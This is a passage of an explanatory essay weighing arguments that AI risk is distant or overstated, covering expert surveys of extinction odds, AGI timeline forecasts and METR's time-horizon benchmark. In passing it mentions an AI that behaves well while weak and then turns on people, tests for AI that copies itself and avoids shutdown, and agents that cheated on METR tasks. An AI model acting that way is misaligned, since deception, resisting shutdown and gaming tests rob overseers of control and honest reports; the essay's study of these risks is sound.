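Two surveys of scepticism about AI risk include all three arguments. Yampolskiy's *AI Risk Skepticism* (2021) calls the date argument "frequent" and attributes the other two only to "some" people. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy (2023), in a longer survey, also call the date argument frequent. Neither survey counts how many people hold each view.

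Both surveys are also by committed opponents of the arguments they list. The 2021 paper compares some sceptics to climate change deniers and suggests ways to make AI researchers less sceptical, while the 2023 paper sorts the arguments by the kind of mistake each supposedly contains. They are useful as lists of arguments, but a reader has to judge the replies separately. Yampolskiy answers the date argument by saying that safeguards may take even longer to develop than superintelligence, and that superintelligence may come early. He answers the futility argument by pointing to the many papers that safety researchers have already published. The first answer is good, but the second shows only that people can write papers about AI safety in advance, not that the papers will help.

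*When Will AI Exceed Human Performance* (2017) reports a 2016 survey in which AI researchers read an extract from Russell's argument about advanced AI. Some 63% then said that working on the problem now was less valuable, or much less valuable, than working on other problems in the field, and only about 8% said it was more valuable. In the 2023 survey reported in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024), 54% called the problem very important or among the most important in the field, and 57% called it harder than other AI problems, but respondents did not generally think it more valuable to work on today than other problems. A researcher could give those answers for any of Ng's three reasons.

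### When early work pays

Russell's point about preparation time leads to a simple rule. Early work is worth doing if:

P(dangerous AI arrives before safeguards are ready) × harm the work would avert > cost of the work

Each of Ng's arguments concerns a different part of this rule. If AI is distant, the probability is low. If early work is futile, it averts little harm. And if there are more urgent problems, working on AI risk means giving up a lot, because the same people could have worked on those instead.

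A forecaster can think AGI is a generation away and still get a high number for the probability. Take someone who gives AGI an 80% chance of arriving before 2100 and, if it does arrive, a median date of 2050, which are the median expert's answers in the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026). That person is committed to a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 (80% × 50%). The same experts put a quarter of the probability before 2039 and three-quarters before 2065, again assuming that AGI comes, which gives 20% and 60%. If safeguards take twenty years to develop, the chance that AGI arrives first depends on when the work starts:

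| Work starts | Safeguards ready | Chance that AGI arrives first |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 2039 | 20% |
| 2026 | 2046 | about 33% (a straight line between 2039 and 2050) |
| 2030 | 2050 | 40% |
| 2045 | 2065 | 60% |

Waiting from 2030 to 2045 therefore adds 20 percentage points to the chance that AGI arrives without safeguards. If AGI is 5 percentage points more likely to cause an existential catastrophe without safeguards than with them, the delay adds one percentage point to the risk of such a catastrophe (20% × 5%). If the early work has only a one in ten chance of producing safeguards that fit the eventual systems, starting in 2030 cuts the risk by 0.1 percentage points, or one in a thousand. With about eight billion people alive, that would save eight million lives on average, not counting later generations. The 5% and the one in ten are invented for illustration, but they would have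 to be much lower before the work stopped being worth a few billion dollars.

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, an interview from September 2019, the economist Robin Hanson put human-level AI at least a century away and perhaps several. He explained that the chance of it arriving soon depends on both the average expected date and how "lumpy" progress is. If AI could arrive in a single leap at any time, an average wait of two centuries would mean a chance of about 1 in 200 each year, or nearly 10% over twenty years. If AI needs thousands of small advances and most are still to come, the chance over the next twenty years is close to zero.

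Hanson expected AI to advance in small steps. He argued that most innovation works that way and that even the record of the best locomotives since about 1800 shows few big jumps. He also relied on experienced AI researchers, who he said agreed pretty uniformly that AI was not close. That support has weakened since 2019. AI has improved quickly, and the experts in the 2026 forecast are far less confident that AGI is remote. Small advances could also produce AGI soon if they come quickly enough.

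Proponents of the date argument have sometimes mistaken a distant forecast for a lack of concern. Oren Etzioni, who ran the Allen Institute for AI, reported in MIT Technology Review's *No, the Experts Don’t Think Superintelligent AI is a Threat to Humanity* (2016) that 67.5% of surveyed researchers said superintelligence was more than 25 years away. He called that beyond the foreseeable horizon and concluded that they did not see a threat. The political scientist Allan Dafoe and Russell replied in *Yes, We Are Worried About the Existential Risk of Artificial Intelligence* that Russell himself had answered "more than 25 years". They added that by the same reasoning people should ignore climate change.

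Dafoe and Russell also recalled that in September 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed the idea of getting energy from atoms as "moonshine", and that Leo Szilard conceived the nuclear chain reaction less than 24 hours later. A leading expert can thus badly overestimate how far off a technology is. But one case doesn't show that experts usually do, and AI researchers have often predicted advances too early.

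### Was early work aimed at the wrong systems?

The futility argument is harder to answer than the date argument because it could be right even if AGI is near. In a 2015 interview quoted by Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy, the computer scientist Michael Littman thought it was fine to raise awareness and explore possibilities, but he compared designing specific safety mechanisms to trying to "engineer airbags before we've thought of the idea of cars."

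Hanson argued that people in the year 1000 could not have done anything useful about nuclear war, social media addiction or police invasions of privacy, and that founding an academic field to study nuclear war then would have been silly. He advised building a field just before it is needed. Russell also thinks the right time to start depends on how long the preparations take, but the two disagree about how near AI is and how much anyone can learn before it arrives. Hanson added that people who wait will know more and, if they save their money, have more to spend. He made an exception for the case where a single AI system could suddenly become too powerful for anyone to influence, since all the useful work would have to be done beforehand, but he thought people overestimated the probability of this.

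People who take the risk seriously have made similar points. The Oxford philosopher Toby Ord wrote in 2014 that we are nearsighted about the future, so someone who spends ten years on one approach to AI safety may find that it addressed the wrong risk, that other researchers would have done the work anyway, or that later tools make it easy. He thought it quite plausible that specific research done then was worth less than a tenth of the same research done later. But he thought other early work, such as recruiting people or finding out which problems matter, could be worth ten times as much as work done later.

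Some early theory now looks poorly aimed. In 2013 Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff studied an AI that acts only on what it can prove, and asked how it could trust a successor that reasons the same way. They ran into Löb's theorem, which implies that a consistent formal system cannot prove that everything it proves is true. This is a problem for a machine that relies on formal proofs, but a language model learns patterns from text, and the theorem is little help in finding out why a chatbot lied.

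Other ideas from before 2015 turned out to be more useful. In 2000 Russell and Andrew Ng published *Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, about how a machine could work out a person's goals by watching them. In 2009 Bradley Knox and Peter Stone trained software agents using a person's approval and disapproval. In 2017 a team from OpenAI and DeepMind asked people to compare pairs of short video clips of an agent's behaviour, trained a model to predict which clip people would prefer, and used its predictions to reward the agent. OpenAI later used much the same method to turn a language model into ChatGPT. Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy also give work on human preferences as an example of alignment research that need not wait for larger models.

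Both sides can cite this history as support. Researchers developed the basic method years before the systems that now depend on it, so Littman's comparison was too pessimistic. But the papers from 2000 and 2009 were ordinary machine-learning research, not attempts to prevent extinction, so a critic can say that the useful ideas would have come along anyway.

Some early warnings were also general enough to still apply after the technology changed. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom described an AI that behaves well while it is weak and turns on people once it is strong enough. His warning did not depend on how the AI worked, and researchers now test language models for similar behaviour. Broad ideas like this seem to have lasted better than detailed designs, as both Littman and Ord would have expected. But a few examples picked with hindsight cannot show how much of the early work was wasted.

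If specific research will be worth ten times more in 2039 than today, the chance that AI comes early does not by itself justify doing it now. In the forecast above, there is a 20% chance that AGI arrives before 2039, which would make any work saved for that year useless. An hour saved until then would still be worth, on average, eight hours of work today (80% × 10).

In *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, Cotton-Barratt (2015) expects more people to work on AI risk as time passes, and each extra person to add less than the one before. If AI comes early, only a few people will have worked on the risk, so each hour of their work will have mattered much more. He argues that people may therefore be putting too little effort into preparing for early AI, even if early AI is unlikely. Center on Long-Term Risk's *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* concludes that funders should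 probably spend more now, even allowing for the possibility that they get a clear warning shortly before AGI arrives and can then spend everything they have left.

Ord's tenfold discount is also harder to defend in 2026. He was writing about a danger that experts put 25 to 35 years away, and nobody knew what kind of system would cause it. Researchers can now test safeguards on language models that millions of people use. In Littman's analogy, the cars that airbags are meant for now exist, although current models may not be the kind of system that will most need safeguards.

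Critics can still argue that the first really dangerous systems will work so differently that today's research won't apply to them. This is plausible if AGI arrives in 2065, but much less so if it arrives in the next few years, because companies would then most likely build it from something like their current models. This futility argument once didn't depend on when AGI would arrive, but it is now most convincing to people who already believe that AGI is distant.

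### Nearer harms first

According to the priorities argument, the people and money devoted to AI safety would do more good elsewhere, for example on biased algorithms, unemployment, pandemics or climate change. This could be true even if AGI were near and early safety work were useful. Yampolskiy replies that a safe superintelligence could help solve all these problems, so work on AI safety is indirectly work on them too. This reply is weak because it assumes that the work will succeed and that superintelligence will come in time to help.

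Ambartsoumean and Yampolskiy answer more convincingly that some technical problems matter for both present and future AI. For example, a way to make chatbots follow instructions reliably would help today's users and may help with more powerful systems. They also deny that society has to choose between working on present AI and working on future AI. They are largely right about public attention, since studies have found little sign that talk of extinction crowds out other concerns. Their claim is less convincing about researchers, who can't spend the same year on two different problems.

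Hanson argues that people who study the future should divide their time among scenarios roughly according to how likely each one is, with some extra weight for extreme consequences. He thought AI was getting far too large a share. His argument supports having fewer people work on AI risk, but still some. How many fewer depends on the probability, and someone who accepts a 40% chance of AGI by 2050 would need a strong reason to make the share small.

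Hanson also worried that if people warn about AI long before the danger is acute, the public will learn to treat such warnings as false alarms and ignore them when they matter. This is a good reason to be careful about announcing dates, but hardly a reason to stop research, most of which the public never hears about.

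## Surveys and forecasts of the odds and the dates

Researchers have no past AI catastrophes to count, so they have asked people how likely one is and how soon dangerous systems could arrive. The answers vary widely with who responds, what the question covers and what respondents are told to assume.

### AI researchers on the odds

AI Impacts, a research project led by Katja Grace, has surveyed AI researchers four times. It invites people who have recently published in leading AI conferences and journals. Its paper *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents in 2016, 738 in 2022, 2,778 in 2023 and 1,580 in the fourth round. AI Impacts sent out that last survey in December 2024 but did not publish the results until September 2026.

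In the 2023 survey, 1,321 of the respondents gave a probability for "future AI advances causing human extinction" or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment" of humanity. The median was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). This wording covers nearly everything that counts as an existential catastrophe, but many readers never saw the part about disempowerment. According to Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks*, the headlines of January 2024 were all variations on a 5% chance that AI could wipe out humanity. The headlines also made the field sound more united than it was, since individual answers ranged from 0% to 100%.

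Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026), an article in the Hungarian business press, describes the fourth round. AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and kept 1,580 after removing people it had invited by mistake. The median answer to the same question rose to 10% and the mean to 18.3%.

The doubling of the median exaggerates the change, because the mean rose by only about two points. People like round numbers such as 5% and 10%, so the median can jump from one to the other when a few respondents change their answers. Across three versions of the question in the fourth round, 51% of respondents gave at least 10%. If two in every hundred respondents had said 5% instead, the combined median would have fallen below 10%. Grace, Sandkühler and Stewart report that between 38% and 51% gave at least 10% in 2023, depending on the wording.

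That dependence on wording is a serious weakness. One version of the question in 2023 covered only catastrophes that happen because humans cannot control future AI, and its median answer was 10%, twice that of the general question. These figures are inconsistent, because the narrower risk cannot be more likely than the general one that includes it. Different people answered the two versions, and their preference for round numbers probably exaggerated the gap, but mentioning a specific cause also seems to make the outcome easier to imagine.

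The main source of bias is that only about a tenth of the people AI Impacts wrote to replied. If the rest would have said 1% on average, the overall mean would have been about 2.7% (10% × 18.3% + 90% × 1%). There is no evidence that they differ that much from those who replied, and they could instead have given higher estimates. Portfolio notes that researchers at the leading AI companies are probably under-represented, because those companies now publish less at the conferences where AI Impacts found its names. Some of these researchers are among the most worried.

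Inviting everyone on a list is still much better than asking whoever turns up. At a public event on AI risk at Harvard, the audience answered nearly the same question before the talks, and their median answer was in the 40–60% range, compared with the researchers' 5%. *Views on AI Existential Risk* attributes much of the difference to the kind of people who choose to attend such an event.

Polling language models, a newer approach, adds even less evidence. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports that the median answer from 241 models, built by 33 developers, was also 10%. The models learned from text that includes the surveys of human experts, so their agreement with the experts is not independent support.

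### Superforecasters and the worried

Superforecasters, people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments about politics and economics, give much lower odds. The Forecasting Research Institute brought 89 of them together with 80 experts on various threats to humanity between June and October 2022. Participants made their own forecasts, then exchanged arguments in teams and could revise their numbers. They could win prizes for good arguments as well as good forecasts.

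Participants in the tournament estimated the probability of extinction, defined as AI reducing the human population below 5,000 by 2100. The median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. For a catastrophe in which AI kills at least a tenth of humanity within a five-year period, the medians were about 2% and 12%. The two groups' estimates did not converge after months of discussion.

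The superforecasters' 0.38% is the best survey evidence for the claim that the risk is exaggerated. It is about a thirteenth of Carlsmith's original 5%, partly because the questions differed. A world in which AI rules eight billion living people would count for Carlsmith but not for the tournament. The tournament's experts and superforecasters also had biases. About four in ten of the experts had been to a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which takes existential risk unusually seriously. The superforecasters had earned their reputation on questions that resolved within a year or two, where they could learn from their mistakes, and nobody has a record of forecasting a century ahead. The tournament also ended a month before ChatGPT came out.

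In 2023 the Institute studied why such people disagree. It recruited 11 sceptics, most of them superforecasters, and 11 worried experts, and asked them for the chance that AI would cause an existential catastrophe (extinction or a collapse from which civilisation never recovers) by 2100. The two groups read each other's arguments, talked to outside experts and debated for weeks. The sceptics' median estimate rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%.

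The participants also looked for cruxes, events before 2030 that would change people's minds about the risk by 2100. One of the best was whether an independent evaluator such as METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, would find that an AI could copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown. The Institute calculated that learning the answer would narrow the gap of about 20 percentage points between the two groups by only about one point on average, weighting each answer by how likely they thought it was. Most of the disagreement was therefore about things that nobody expected to observe within seven years. The sceptics gave great weight to how slowly the world usually changes and how hard it would be to kill everyone, which short-term tests do not settle.

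The two sides were much closer over a longer period. The sceptics gave a 30% chance, and the worried group 40%, that within a thousand years AI would cause extinction, a major fall in population or very low well-being. This question also covered disasters short of extinction. Even so, many of the sceptics thought that AI could do harm but that the worst was unlikely to happen this century. Their views support the claim that the risk is distant more than the claim that it is overstated.

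The highest figures come from people who work or have worked at AI companies, and they often rest on different conditions. *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) reports that Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, put the risk of extinction at about 50% without giving a date. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly said 70% within three years, but only if there is no regulation or coordinated slowdown. Someone who agreed with him but thought a slowdown fairly likely could give a much lower overall figure. Irving's estimate comes from interviews by the non-profit Palisade Research, which found its interviewees through its own contacts. SMARTmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* notes that Palisade admits its sample overrepresents members of safety teams.

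### Why so few name extinction as their main worry

Portfolio mentions a study that seems to contradict all of these numbers. Only 3% of the more than 4,000 AI researchers in it named existential risk as their main concern in reply to an open question. That doesn't mean the other 97% dismiss the danger, since they could take it seriously but worry more about something else.

However, the question measures priority, and people choose a main concern based on how likely a harm is, how soon it will come, how bad it would be and whether they see it in their own work. If a thousand researchers all thought AI had a 10% chance of causing extinction and was certain to spread disinformation, they could all name disinformation as their main concern. The share naming extinction would then be zero, even though their median probability of extinction was 10%. Because the question is open, people also name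 only what comes to mind first.

The AI Impacts survey shows the same pattern among people who did give probabilities. In the fourth round, 83% thought that AI making false information easier to spread deserved substantial or extreme concern, and 46% thought the same of powerful AI with badly set goals. The survey's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment was 10%.

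*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) shows how poorly rankings of concern track even severity. In its Delphi study, where experts answer in several rounds and see the group's earlier results, 272 participants chose the three kinds of risk, out of 24, that most worried them for 2025 to 2030. The most popular choice, weapons and cyberattacks, got only 26.8%. Overreliance on AI ranked eighth among these concerns but twentieth when experts in each field rated how severe the harms would be.

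NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* reports that experts in the same project gave a 10% chance of catastrophic harm within five years if nobody adds further safeguards. They defined catastrophic harm as more than a million deaths or more than $100 billion in losses, so readers should not mistake the 10% for a chance of extinction.

The 3% still tells us something about the priorities argument. Few AI researchers think extinction is the first thing to worry about.

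### Dates depend on the milestone

The main forecasts of when AI will match or surpass people range from 2027 to 2098. They come from AI Impacts' fourth survey, the Forecasting Research Institute's standing panel of experts, the public forecasting site Metaculus, and the AI Futures Project. The table shows the year by which the forecasters give each milestone at least a 50% chance of being reached.

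| Forecasters | Milestone | Year |
|---|---|---|
| AI Futures Project, November 2026 | AI that can take over AI research | 2027 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | "Weakly general" AI, which passes set tests of conversation, reasoning and school mathematics and plays a video game | 2028 |
| Metaculus users, July 2026 | General AI, which passes harder tests, including assembling a model car | 2032 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people | 2042 |
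| The Institute's superforecasters, spring 2026 | AI better than nine in ten professionals in every mainly non-physical occupation | 2047, if before 2100 |
| The Institute's experts, spring 2026 | The same | 2050, if before 2100 |
| AI Impacts' respondents, December 2024 | Machines that could do every occupation | 2098 |

The strangest gap is the 56 years between AI Impacts' date for machines that do every task better and more cheaply than people (2042) and its date for machines that can do every job (2098). Sceptics and worried writers can therefore quote different dates from the same survey. Jobs consist of tasks, so a machine that does every task better and more cheaply could presumably do every job. Portfolio reports that AI Impacts is not sure why the dates differ. As *AI Impacts 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* explains, different respondents answer the two questions, so nobody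 sees the contradiction. Perhaps people think of computer work when asked about "every task" and of nurses and judges when asked about "every occupation".

On the first of these questions, the date moved from 2061 in the 2016 survey to 2059 in 2022, 2047 in 2023 and 2042 in the latest round, so the expected wait shrank from 45 years to 18 in eight years. Respondents to the earlier poll in Müller and Bostrom's *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (2016) gave even odds by around 2040 to 2050 and a 90% chance by 2075, but they were asked about a lower bar, AI that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person. Some of them had attended conferences on AGI, and such people tend to expect it sooner.

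AI Impacts also tells respondents to assume that science continues without major disruption. The dates in its survey therefore don't account for wars, bans or perhaps a collapse in funding. A researcher who expected a long AI winter could still answer 2042, so the survey provides little evidence about whether another winter is coming.

The Institute's dates assume that AGI arrives before 2100, but the median expert's figures imply a 20% chance that it does not. Including that chance, the overall probability of AGI reaches 50% only when the conditional probability reaches 62.5% (80% × 62.5% = 50%). The experts' conditional dates are 2050 for 50% and 2065 for 75%, and a straight line between them puts 62.5% at about 2057. The condition alone therefore makes AGI look about seven years nearer.

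The panel's 80% is also hard to interpret because it is the chance that most panelists will agree that AGI exists. The Institute uses such questions when no official source could settle the answer, but they are easy to misreport. An earlier forecast was first reported as a 23% probability of rapid progress. According to the correction in Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the average expert expected 23% of panelists to say, in 2030, that AI had most closely followed a scenario of rapid progress. An expert who was sure that progress would be moderate, but expected a quarter of their colleagues to call it rapid, might also answer about 23%.

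*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports forecasts from a panel that includes several hundred computer scientists, economists, policy specialists and people in industry. The great majority of their forecasts fall far short of what the heads of AI companies predict. About half of the variation in the forecasts comes from differences between experts and the other half from each expert's own uncertainty, so a single median date leaves out a lot of disagreement and doubt.

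Anyone can take part in Metaculus, which attracts people with a strong interest in AI. By July 2026, about 1,800 users had answered its question on weakly general AI, and about 1,900 had answered its question on general AI. The answers to the two questions differ by four years, mostly because the tests for general AI are harder. An AI could pass a fixed set of tests long before it replaced most workers.

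In a 2025 report by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a scientific society, 76% of respondents thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Most of the 475 respondents were academics, who may see less of the newest work than company researchers do. The question was about current approaches and did not ask for a date, so a respondent could answer "very unlikely" and expect someone to find the missing idea next year. Sceptics still often cite the 76% as evidence that AGI is distant.

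A poll by the news site Cybernews suggests that many researchers do think that way. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* reports that 52.4% of the 103 researchers who answered in October 2026 thought AGI needed a fundamental breakthrough. Yet 66% said AGI already existed (22.3%) or expected it within two years (24.3%) or in three to five years (19.4%), so at least some respondents must have held both views. The sample is too small to represent the field, and the poll used an easier definition of AGI, a system that matches a well-trained person over a wide range of intellectual tasks.

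### The dates of the AI Futures Project

The AI Futures Project has revised its dates more often than anyone else. When it published *AI 2027* in April 2025, Daniel Kokotajlo, its best-known member, thought 2027 was the single most likely year for an intelligence explosion. His median was already 2028, a year later than the title, as Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* explained at the time. A forecast with a long tail of later dates often has a median later than its most likely year.

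Eight months later, the AI Futures Project published its *AI Futures Model* (2025), which put the full automation of coding about three to five years later than its previous model had, largely because the group expected less help from AI before that point. The press treated this as a retreat. Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând* repeated a Guardian story that gave 2034 as the new date for superintelligence.

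Forecast dates moved earlier again in 2026. In the AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Kokotajlo's median for an "automated coder" moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. The update defines this milestone as the point at which an AGI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. In November the group said that the intelligence explosion would probably happen in 2027 "after all". According to the group's main results, as quoted by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz in *Quickly, There's No Time*, a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and there is a 35–65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028. Both forecasts assume no substantial deliberate slowdown.

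The largest reason was a report in which METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as in the past, mostly because of AI. METR's range was wide, from 1.3 to 3 times the old rate. Kokotajlo's colleague Eli Lifland moved his median for the superhuman researcher from around 2030 to 2027.

A group that moves a date by years and then back again within twelve months cannot know it very precisely, even if it is right to revise its forecasts when the evidence changes, so its ranges deserve more attention than its medians. Mowshowitz accepts the direction of the latest change but still puts the chance of the superhuman researcher arriving in 2027 at under 50%. He says he would be surprised, though not shocked, if nothing close to it existed by the end of 2028.

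### Forecasts that came too early

Since the 1960s, people have often expected human-level AI too soon. In 1993 the science-fiction writer and mathematician Vernor Vinge said that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, a period that ended in 2023. Elon Musk wrote in March 2024 that AI would probably be smarter than any single human in 2025, but few researchers think this happened.

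Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala collected 95 predictions of human-level AI for a 2012 study, *How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To*. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction was made, and the experts' predictions closely resembled both amateurs' predictions and earlier ones that had already failed. This is a good reason to distrust any one expert's date. However, Armstrong and Sotala collected public statements, and people with dramatic forecasts are more likely to publish them. Surveys reduce this problem by asking people who would not otherwise have shared a forecast.

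A curve that fits past data well can mislead as badly as a confident expert. *The Singularity Has a Distribution* (2026) describes a curve that von Foerster, Mora and Amiot fitted in 1960 to two thousand years of world population, which implied that population would become infinite on Friday 13 November 2026. That day has passed, and population growth has slowed greatly since the 1960s. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion assume a similar feedback, in which growth speeds up further growth, and they fail in the same way if something interrupts that feedback.

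### Forecasts that came too late

In the past few years, forecasters have mostly underestimated the speed of AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, the median expert expected AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected it in 2035. OpenAI and Google DeepMind both reported gold-level scores in July 2025. Sceptics like to cite the superforecasters' low odds of extinction, but on this question the superforecasters were further off than the experts. Their error weakens any part of their case for low odds that relied on slow progress. It doesn't refute the odds themselves, since someone can underestimate how fast AI learns mathematics and still be right that it won't kill everyone.

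The Institute's newer panel seems to have made the same mistake. In a 2026 report on the future of AI research, the Institute said recent benchmark results suggested that the panel's median expert was substantially underestimating progress.

The panel also gave a 60% chance that by 2040 AI would solve, or substantially help solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems, mathematical questions that each carry a million-dollar award. A quarter of the experts gave 81% and another quarter only 30%, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). In November 2026, Mowshowitz reported in *AI #196* that Anthropic's Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved one of the problems, the Riemann Hypothesis, in a form that a computer can check. If mathematicians accept the proof, it came about fourteen years before the deadline. Spread evenly over fifteen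 years, the panel's 60% amounts to about 4% a year. One early success can't show that a forecast was badly wrong, but several would make a bias more likely.

*AI 2027* predicted some progress too early and some too late. In early 2026 its authors graded its predictions for 2025 and found that the numerical measures had advanced at very roughly 65% of the predicted pace, while most of the descriptive predictions were on schedule. By November the group thought that, if METR was right, AI's acceleration of AI research was five months ahead of the scenario. Kokotajlo had thought there was only about a 4% chance that benchmarks and other measures would accelerate as much as they did.

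The authors graded their own work, which is a reason for caution, but the result they published made them look too hasty. Kokotajlo's earlier record also counts in his favour. In 2021, more than a year before ChatGPT, he predicted $100 million training runs and American export controls on AI chips. But he became famous partly because those forecasts came true, and people whose equally confident forecasts failed are much harder to find.

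## Measurements of how fast AI is improving

The AI Futures Project, which has often moved its forecast dates, has called METR's time horizon the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*. The time horizon is the length of task a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50%, measured by how long the task takes skilled humans.

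### How METR computes a time horizon

Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, introduced the measure because ordinary test scores are hard to interpret. A rise from 60% to 70% doesn't tell anyone what work a model can now do. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes the procedure:

1. METR assembles tasks, mainly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. Each task is self-contained, and a program can check whether the result is right.
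2. METR pays skilled professionals to do the tasks as fast as they can, and takes the geometric mean of the successful times. Where it has no reliable times, it uses estimates.
3. An AI agent attempts each task six times. Reviewers look for runs in which the agent cheated, and rescore them if necessary.
4. METR fits a curve that predicts the agent's chance of success from the time a person needs.

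If t is the human time for a task and h is the model's time horizon, the curve has this form:

P(success) = 1 ÷ (1 + (t/h)^β)

When t equals h, the model succeeds half the time. The number β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer.

A two-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, not how long the AI works alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people on the tasks they finish. The 50% success rate is an average, and the AI's chance of success varies between tasks of similar length. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. The human times come from people who are new to the project, so someone who already knows the code might need much less time.

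### From minutes to hours

In January, METR (2026) re-estimated 14 models on a larger set of 228 tasks. The first five rows below come from that update. The range for Claude Opus 4.6 comes from *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), and the figure for Claude Mythos Preview comes from Faster, Please's *AI can do the work. Companies still aren't sure they trust it*.

| Model | Released | 50% time horizon | Confidence interval |
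|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 3.5 minutes | 1.6 to 6.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | February 2025 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes |
| o3 | April 2025 | 121 minutes | 74 to 201 minutes |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | February 2026 | about 12 hours | 5 to 66 hours |
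| Claude Mythos Preview | early 2026 | roughly 16 hours | too long for METR's tasks to measure reliably |

In March 2026 METR corrected a statistical mistake, lowering its figures for recent models by up to 20%, so the later January values are slightly too high.

Estimates of how fast the horizon is growing depend on where the trend line starts. In METR's January update, the doubling time was 196 days since 2019, 131 days since 2023 and 89 days since 2024. Those rates would multiply the horizon by about 4, 7 and 17 in a year. The estimates also depend on which tasks are used. On METR's older set, the doubling time since 2024 was 109 days rather than 89. Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute later estimated doubling times of about four months.

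The difference between these rates matters less when the target is near. A working month is about 167 hours, a little over three doublings from 16 hours. A model would reach it in about 10 months at the fastest rate and about 22 at the slowest. Either date would be well ahead of the original forecast by Kwa and colleagues, who in March 2025 expected AI to automate many month-long software tasks within five years. Both estimates assume that the trend continues and that the 16-hour starting figure is right.

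### The weak points of the chart

The starting figure is doubtful because METR had few long tasks. Only 31 of its 228 tasks take people eight hours or more, and METR had timed people on just five of those. Claude Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so METR could not tell how much more the model could do. METR's David Rein wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." Lee concluded that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could be a statistical artefact. In June, METR's figure for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended on how METR scored runs in which the model had cheated, and METR did not consider the result robust.

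Success half the time is also a low standard for most work. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours* gives that model's horizon on the older tasks as 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% success and only 27 minutes at 80%. The 2025 paper *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?* considers a simple explanation for this kind of gap, that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute the task would take a human. If so, an agent with the same 50% horizon would reach 80% success on tasks of about 93 minutes, much longer than Claude Opus 4.5's 27. If METR's curve still holds for very short tasks, Claude's 50% and 80% horizons imply 99% success only on tasks of about seven seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because it would need many more very short tasks to measure them.

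However, the 80% horizon has grown about as fast as the 50% horizon. Claude Opus 4.5's 50% horizon is about 11 times its 80% horizon, a gap of three and a half doublings. If the horizon doubles every four months, a sceptic who insists on 80% success can therefore add about 14 months to a forecast, which is too short a delay to make AGI remote.

A more serious problem is that equal distances on METR's chart may not be equal steps in difficulty. Each tenfold increase in task length covers the same distance, but going from 3-minute tasks to 30-minute tasks could be easier or harder than going from 30 minutes to five hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026), a statistical reanalysis of METR's data, treats the horizon as a measure of ability tied to one set of tasks, and the full curve of success rates as a more complete summary than the 50% point alone.

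METR's tasks are also neater than most work. In its earlier studies, agents did worse on messy tasks, and much worse when people judged the whole result than when a program checked it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), METR's update of 20 November, added far longer tasks and more open-ended ones. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), some abilities are still growing exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new evaluations, its staff found none of the designs useful, and the models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

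A plausible cause of the split is that companies improve their models through reinforcement learning, in which a model tries many answers and training rewards the good ones. This works best where a program can check the answer at once, as in mathematics. Mowshowitz reports that after Claude helped produce the claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, Anthropic used Claude to shorten it from 17.4 million lines of computer-checkable code to 76,000. No program can check whether a new research direction is a good one, and the answer may take years to become clear.

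### The Epoch index and two benchmarks

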